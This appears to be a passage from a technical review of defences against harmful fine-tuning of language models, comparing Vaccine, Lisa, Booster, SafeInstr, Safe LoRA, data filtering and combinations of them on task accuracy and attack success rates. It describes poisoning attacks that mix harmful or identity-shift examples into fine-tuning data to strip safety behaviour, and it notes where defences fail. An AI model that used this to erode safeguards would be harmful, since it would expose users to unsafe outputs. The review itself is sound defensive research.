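| | | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.09 | 83 | 81 | 2 | 97, 98 |

Lisa protects most consistently but also loses the most task accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen-2.5-7B solved 77.7% of the GSM8K problems before any training, 86.8% after plain fine-tuning and 78.5% with Lisa, so Lisa kept 8% of the gain. The attack success rate with Lisa was 19.1%, against 19.0% before training. The customer would have received a model that scored almost the same on both measures as the one they started with. Lisa kept 27% of the gain on Llama-3.2-3B and 21% on OpenBookQA.

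SafeInstr and Safe LoRA lowered accuracy by two points or less, but they hardly protected the model from Hu and colleagues' harmful data. Vaccine did worse still in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. Compared with plain fine-tuning, it both raised the harmful score and lowered accuracy in five of six tests.

### Developers' figures and rivals' figures

Huang and colleagues described Vaccine's loss as at most 1.8%, but the largest loss in the table is 7.7 points. They gave Lisa's maximum loss as 0.43%, which is its average shortfall on SST-2 against alternation without the penalty. The shortfall against plain fine-tuning is 0.57 points, and their own experiments on GSM8K with Llama-2-7B show a loss of 4.2 points. Booster's developers found changes of less than two points in either direction on Llama-2-7B, but other researchers have found larger gains and losses.

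Tests of a defence can be biased whether its developer or a rival runs them. A rival promoting a new defence has little reason to spend time tuning an older one, and a developer has little reason to improve the plain run that the defence has to beat. Lu and colleagues studied the effect of different settings on their own method but used the official settings for Vaccine, Lisa and Booster, which the developers had chosen for other models. Entesari and Fazlyab also copied rivals' settings from the original papers where they could. They gave Vaccine and Booster 20 passes of safety training and the plain run three, so any difference in accuracy in that comparison combines the effect of the defence with that of the extra safety training.

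Two retests of Booster by developers of competing defences point in opposite directions, and both are hard to dismiss as careless work. Nguyen and colleagues found that Booster beat their own defence on GSM8K accuracy with all three models, and that its gain over plain fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B was larger than its developers had reported. I would put more trust in results like these, which go against the interests of whoever reports them. The PATCHER researchers tuned Booster for their own model instead of reusing the published settings, and it still lost at least half its arithmetic accuracy.

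### A common toolkit that leaves out the user's task

One remedy is for a third party to run every defence under the same conditions. Hossain and colleagues built SafeTuneBed to do this because so few defences had been tested on the same datasets. To demonstrate it, they ran plain LoRA fine-tuning, Lisa and Vaccine on Llama-2-7b-Chat with seven user tasks and harmful ratios of 0, 0.05 and 0.3.

Their appendix describes tests on held-out examples of each task, but they report results for MMLU and MT-Bench instead. MMLU accuracy stayed at about 46% with plain fine-tuning and Lisa, and was between 44% and 46% with Vaccine at the highest harmful ratio. MT-Bench ratings were about 6.8 to 7.0 out of 10 for plain fine-tuning and Lisa, and modestly lower for Vaccine after some tasks. The researchers reasonably conclude that none of the defences does much damage to general ability. But a defence that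 blocked all learning would also pass both tests, so they would not have revealed that Lisa left Qwen-2.5-7B almost untrained.

With clean data, Lisa's attack success rate was as high as 39%, while plain fine-tuning and Vaccine ranged from 12% to 25%. Lisa was safer than both only when there was a lot of harmful data. The scoring rule may partly explain this, because it counts an answer as safe only if it contains a refusal phrase. If Lisa's safety data came from BeaverTails, as in the original experiments, some of the safe answers in it weren't refusals, so training with Lisa would have taught a model that already refused well to answer in other ways.

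### Why the results disagree

Much of the variation comes from the task. With the same model and training settings, Lu and colleagues found that Vaccine, Lisa and Booster lost between 0.3 and 2.1 points on SST-2 but between 6.6 and 10.6 on GSM8K. This pattern can be harder to see when the plain score is low. In Nguyen and colleagues' plain run, Llama-2-7B solved 10.9% of the GSM8K problems, so Lisa's loss of only 1.7 points was 15% of the score.

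The large GSM8K losses on Llama-3.1-8B may have occurred because the defences damaged the model's existing arithmetic ability, rather than because they blocked learning. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the instruction-tuned version scored 86% before fine-tuning and 83% after plain fine-tuning. If Lu and colleagues used the same version, it had little arithmetic left to learn, so blocked learning can't explain the losses. Safety training is a plausible cause, because Vaccine and Booster need their own alignment stage and Lisa repeatedly trains on safety data. Extra safety training also lowered Qwen-3.5-4B's arithmetic score in Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments.

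The effect of the model is hard to separate from the quality of the reference run. Booster gained 5.4 points on Llama-2-7B and lost 6.6 on Llama-3.1-8B. The reference run for Llama-2-7B probably stopped before the model had learned the task, which left room for a defence to look better, while Llama-3.1-8B could already do arithmetic. Vaccine's very large losses on Mistral-7B suggest that the model and its settings matter more for that defence.

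Lisa also needs enough training steps to switch many times between safety data and user data. Huang and colleagues' main SST-2 runs lasted about 20 of its default 1,000-step cycles. Lu and colleagues' runs used 1,000 examples in batches of 32 and lasted only about 630 steps. If they kept the default cycle, training ended before the first cycle did, and the model could barely move from its starting point.

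In Huang and colleagues' own ablations, using the penalty without any turns on safety data gave an average SST-2 accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 94.8% for full Lisa. On GSM8K, accuracy was 4.2%, about the same as before fine-tuning. Too few switches could therefore explain why Lisa learned so little in some retests. It doesn't explain why Lisa lost only 0.2 points on SST-2 in Nguyen and colleagues' runs of about 1,250 steps, unless they shortened the turns. Hossain and colleagues shortened the turns for some tasks, using 10 safety steps and 90 user steps for dialogue summaries.

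Learning rates in the retests ranged from 0.00001 (Lu, Nguyen) to 0.0003 (some of Hu's runs). The sweep in *Antidote* showed that the rate can change the results for Vaccine, which lowered both accuracy and harm at low rates but had little effect on either at high ones. Similarly, most of Hu and colleagues' results for SafeInstr and Safe LoRA came from runs with a high rate and showed small accuracy losses and little protection. But the harmful data could explain these results equally well, because Hu and colleagues changed the rate only when they also changed the harmful data.

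They tried three kinds of harmful data with dialogue summaries as the user task. The learning rate was 0.0003 for the identity-shift examples and 0.0001 for the other two:

| Harmful examples | Attack success rate, plain (%) | With SafeInstr (%) | With Safe LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers to harmful requests | 98 | 93 | 99 |
| Milder red-teaming conversations | 16 | 0 | 18 |
| Identity-shift examples with nothing openly harmful in them | 75 | 8 | 62 |

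SafeInstr worked well against the identity-shift examples despite the higher rate, so a high rate alone doesn't explain its failure against the direct answers. The summary score was within two points of plain fine-tuning in every case. SafeInstr's accuracy loss was therefore much the same whether it worked or failed, so the loss measured under a mild attack can't be used to predict how much strong protection would reduce accuracy.

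Finally, researchers run the same defence at different strengths. Hossain and colleagues set Vaccine's perturbation length $\rho$ to 0.1, which was too low to give any benefit in tests by Vaccine's developers.

### Vaccine with Lisa

Vaccine changes the provider's safety training and Lisa changes the user's fine-tuning, so they fit together without modification. Huang and colleagues tested all four combinations on Llama-2-7B with 5,000 SST-2 examples, averaging over harmful ratios from 0 to 0.3:

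| Safety training | User's fine-tuning | SST-2 accuracy (%) | Accuracy cost (points) | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Plain | 95.32 | | 48.3 |
| Vaccine | Plain | 94.47 | 0.85 | 46.9 |
| Ordinary | Lisa | 94.75 | 0.57 | 39.6 |
| Vaccine | Lisa | 93.97 | 1.35 | 32.9 |

The separate accuracy losses from Vaccine and Lisa sum to 1.42 points, very close to the loss when the two are combined. The agreement is partly luck, because differences this small are within sampling error on 872 test sentences. Together, the defences lowered the harmful score by 15.4 points, more than the sum of their separate reductions of 1.4 points for Vaccine and 8.7 for Lisa.

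A likely reason is that Lisa preserves whatever safety the model starts with. After fine-tuning on clean data, the Vaccine model had a harmful score of 26.6, compared with 34.6 for the model with ordinary safety training. Plain fine-tuning on harmful data removed that advantage, while Lisa kept most of it.

For customers with clean data, the combination works less well than Vaccine alone. It lowers their accuracy by 1.4 points, while Vaccine alone doesn't lower it, and its harmful score is slightly higher (27.9 instead of 26.6). The paper's text describes the combination as the safest in every group, which is incorrect for this one.

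Huang and colleagues tested Vaccine and Lisa together only on SST-2. On GSM8K with the same model, Vaccine alone lowered accuracy by 3.0 points and Lisa alone by 4.2. If the losses added up there too, combining the defences would lower accuracy by about 7 points, a third of the 22% that plain fine-tuning reached.

There is no general reason to expect the accuracy loss from combined defences to equal the sum of their separate losses, though. Lisa itself combines alternation with a penalty. On SST-2, alternation alone lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and the penalty alone by 8.3, but together they lowered it by 0.6, because each switch lets the penalty's reference point move. Two restrictions might also lower accuracy by less than the sum of their separate effects if they block the same updates. If they block different updates, they could leave the model with no way to learn the task.

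### Vaccine with a weight penalty

In the Vaccine experiments, Huang and colleagues also added EWC, the penalty on distance from the safety-trained weights, to the user's fine-tuning. They tried three strengths $\lambda$, each a thousand times the last. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then the harmful score:

| Version | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, before fine-tuning | 17.6, 43.8 | 28.8, 43.8 | 2.2, 43.8 |
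| Vaccine, plain fine-tuning | 93.8, 48.2 | 89.2, 47.8 | 20.2, 69.4 |
| With EWC, $\lambda = 10^6$ | 93.6, 48.8 | 89.0, 48.0 | 21.2, 69.8 |
| With EWC, $\lambda = 10^9$ | 92.2, 44.6 | 88.0, 44.8 | 19.4, 70.0 |
| With EWC, $\lambda = 10^{12}$ | 54.4, 43.0 | 58.6, 43.2 | 6.2, 42.8 |

The middle setting is a reasonable trade-off on the two classification tasks. It prevents at least three-quarters of the rise in the harmful score and lowers accuracy by 1.6 points on SST-2 and 1.2 on AG News. It gives no protection on GSM8K. The strongest setting prevents the whole rise on all three tasks, but the model keeps only about half of its accuracy gain on the classification tasks and 22% on GSM8K.

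GSM8K probably needed a stronger penalty because its training was longer. Its 5,000 examples and 50 passes took about 50,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for SST-2. Longer training gives the model more time to change despite a weak penalty. A provider that chose $\lambda = 10^9$ from the SST-2 results would therefore leave customers with larger jobs unprotected.

The researchers didn't test any value between $10^9$ and $10^{12}$. Any useful setting for GSM8K would have to be in that range. Testing more values there would show whether the defence starts to protect the model before the model loses most of its accuracy on arithmetic.

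### Filtering the data first

Filtering is an obvious partner for other defences because it removes harmful examples before they can do any damage. In the Lisa experiments, Huang and colleagues ran the BeaverTails classifier over the user's data, deleted what it flagged, and then fine-tuned with or without Lisa. Their published averages include a run with no SST-2 examples at all, where accuracy was between 17% and 36%. Leaving that run out gives these averages for harmful ratios from 0.1 to 0.8:

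| Method | SST-2 accuracy (%) | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 94.6 | 46.0 |
| Lisa | 93.8 | 39.6 |
| Filter, then plain fine-tuning | 95.1 | 39.6 |
| Filter, then Lisa | 94.5 | 34.3 |

The filter matched Lisa on safety and slightly raised accuracy. Using both lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points compared with plain fine-tuning, a smaller drop than with Lisa alone. The small gain from filtering could be due to chance, but harmful examples may plausibly interfere with learning to classify film reviews.

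A filter protects less as the harmful ratio *p* rises, even if its error rates stay the same. With 5,000 examples and *p* = 0.1, the classifier's published error rates imply that about 39 harmful examples get through, which is under 1% of the remaining data. With *p* = 0.8, about 308 get through, and the filter removes most of the data, so nearly a quarter of what remains is harmful. The harmful score after filtering and plain fine-tuning rose accordingly, from 35.0 to 43.2. When the filter was combined with Lisa, the score stayed between 33.7 and 35.5.

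This test probably overstates how well the filter works. The same classifier removed the harmful examples and then scored the model's answers. Any harmful examples it misses stay in the training data, and if the model learns to give similar answers, the classifier may miss those too. The harmful examples also came from BeaverTails, the collection the classifier was built for. The experiment also did not test the filter on clean data, where it can only remove useful examples.

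Hu and colleagues filter by the effect that an example would have on the model's refusals. They first fine-tune normally and test the result. If it is safe, they do nothing more, so most customers with clean data should lose no accuracy. Otherwise they score each example $x$ by

$$\text{score}(x) = g(x)^\top \nabla S$$

Here $g(x)$ is the gradient of the training loss on the example, and $S$ measures how much more likely the model is to begin its answer to a harmful prompt with "I" (as in "I cannot") than with "Sure". A training step on a high-scoring example would make a refusal less likely. The program removes the examples with the highest scores and fine-tunes again. Scoring takes about as long as one pass over the data.

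With the 100 direct answers to harmful requests mixed into the fine-tuning data, the filter kept the attack success rate at or below 5% on all five user tasks. Compared with plain fine-tuning, the summary score was unchanged, AG News accuracy fell by one point and GSM8K accuracy rose by four. On two sets of science questions, accuracy fell from 97% to 94% and from 81% to 79%, and the filtered model kept about 70% of the gain from fine-tuning in each case. The filter may have deleted harmless questions along with the harmful examples. Hu and colleagues didn't combine it with another defence, but a provider could, because the filter leaves the training method unchanged.

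### Perturbing embeddings and weights in the same step

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* combines two alignment-stage defences, Vaccine and Booster, in a method called VaccineBooster. Each training step computes a safety gradient $g_s$ with perturbed embeddings, as in Vaccine. It also computes the gradient on harmful answers before and after a simulated harmful step, $g_h$ and $\tilde{g}_h$, as in Booster. The update then uses

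$$g_s + \lambda\,(g_h - \tilde{g}_h)$$

A step needs about four forward and backward passes instead of one, but the provider pays for this only once.

The researchers fine-tuned the hardened Llama-2-7B on partly harmful data and compared it with versions that had only one of the two parts. VaccineBooster had the lowest score from OpenAI's moderation model, 0.315, while the version with only Booster's part refused most often, 50% of the time. The researchers interpret this as a trade-off in which perturbing embeddings makes the content safer and weakening the harmful gradient preserves refusals. They acknowledge that the evidence is limited. With ten test prompts, 50% is five refusals, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%.

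The tests of VaccineBooster measured harmful keywords, refusals and the moderation score, but not whether the model learned the user's task, so the defence's effect on task accuracy is unknown.

The printed formula gives some reason to expect a larger cost than Vaccine's. Vaccine divides one perturbation budget $\rho$ among all the layers. VaccineBooster gives each layer the full amount:

$$\delta_l = \rho\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}$$

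Llama-2-7B has 32 attention layers, so the combined perturbation is $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7, times as long for the same $\rho$. With $\rho = 2$, its total length would be about 11. In the original Vaccine experiments, a total length of 10 lowered SST-2 accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%. Booster raised accuracy in several tests on the same model, so its part might offset some of that loss, but it could also add to it. Fine-tuning the hardened model on clean GSM8K data, with each part alone and then with both, would show which happens.
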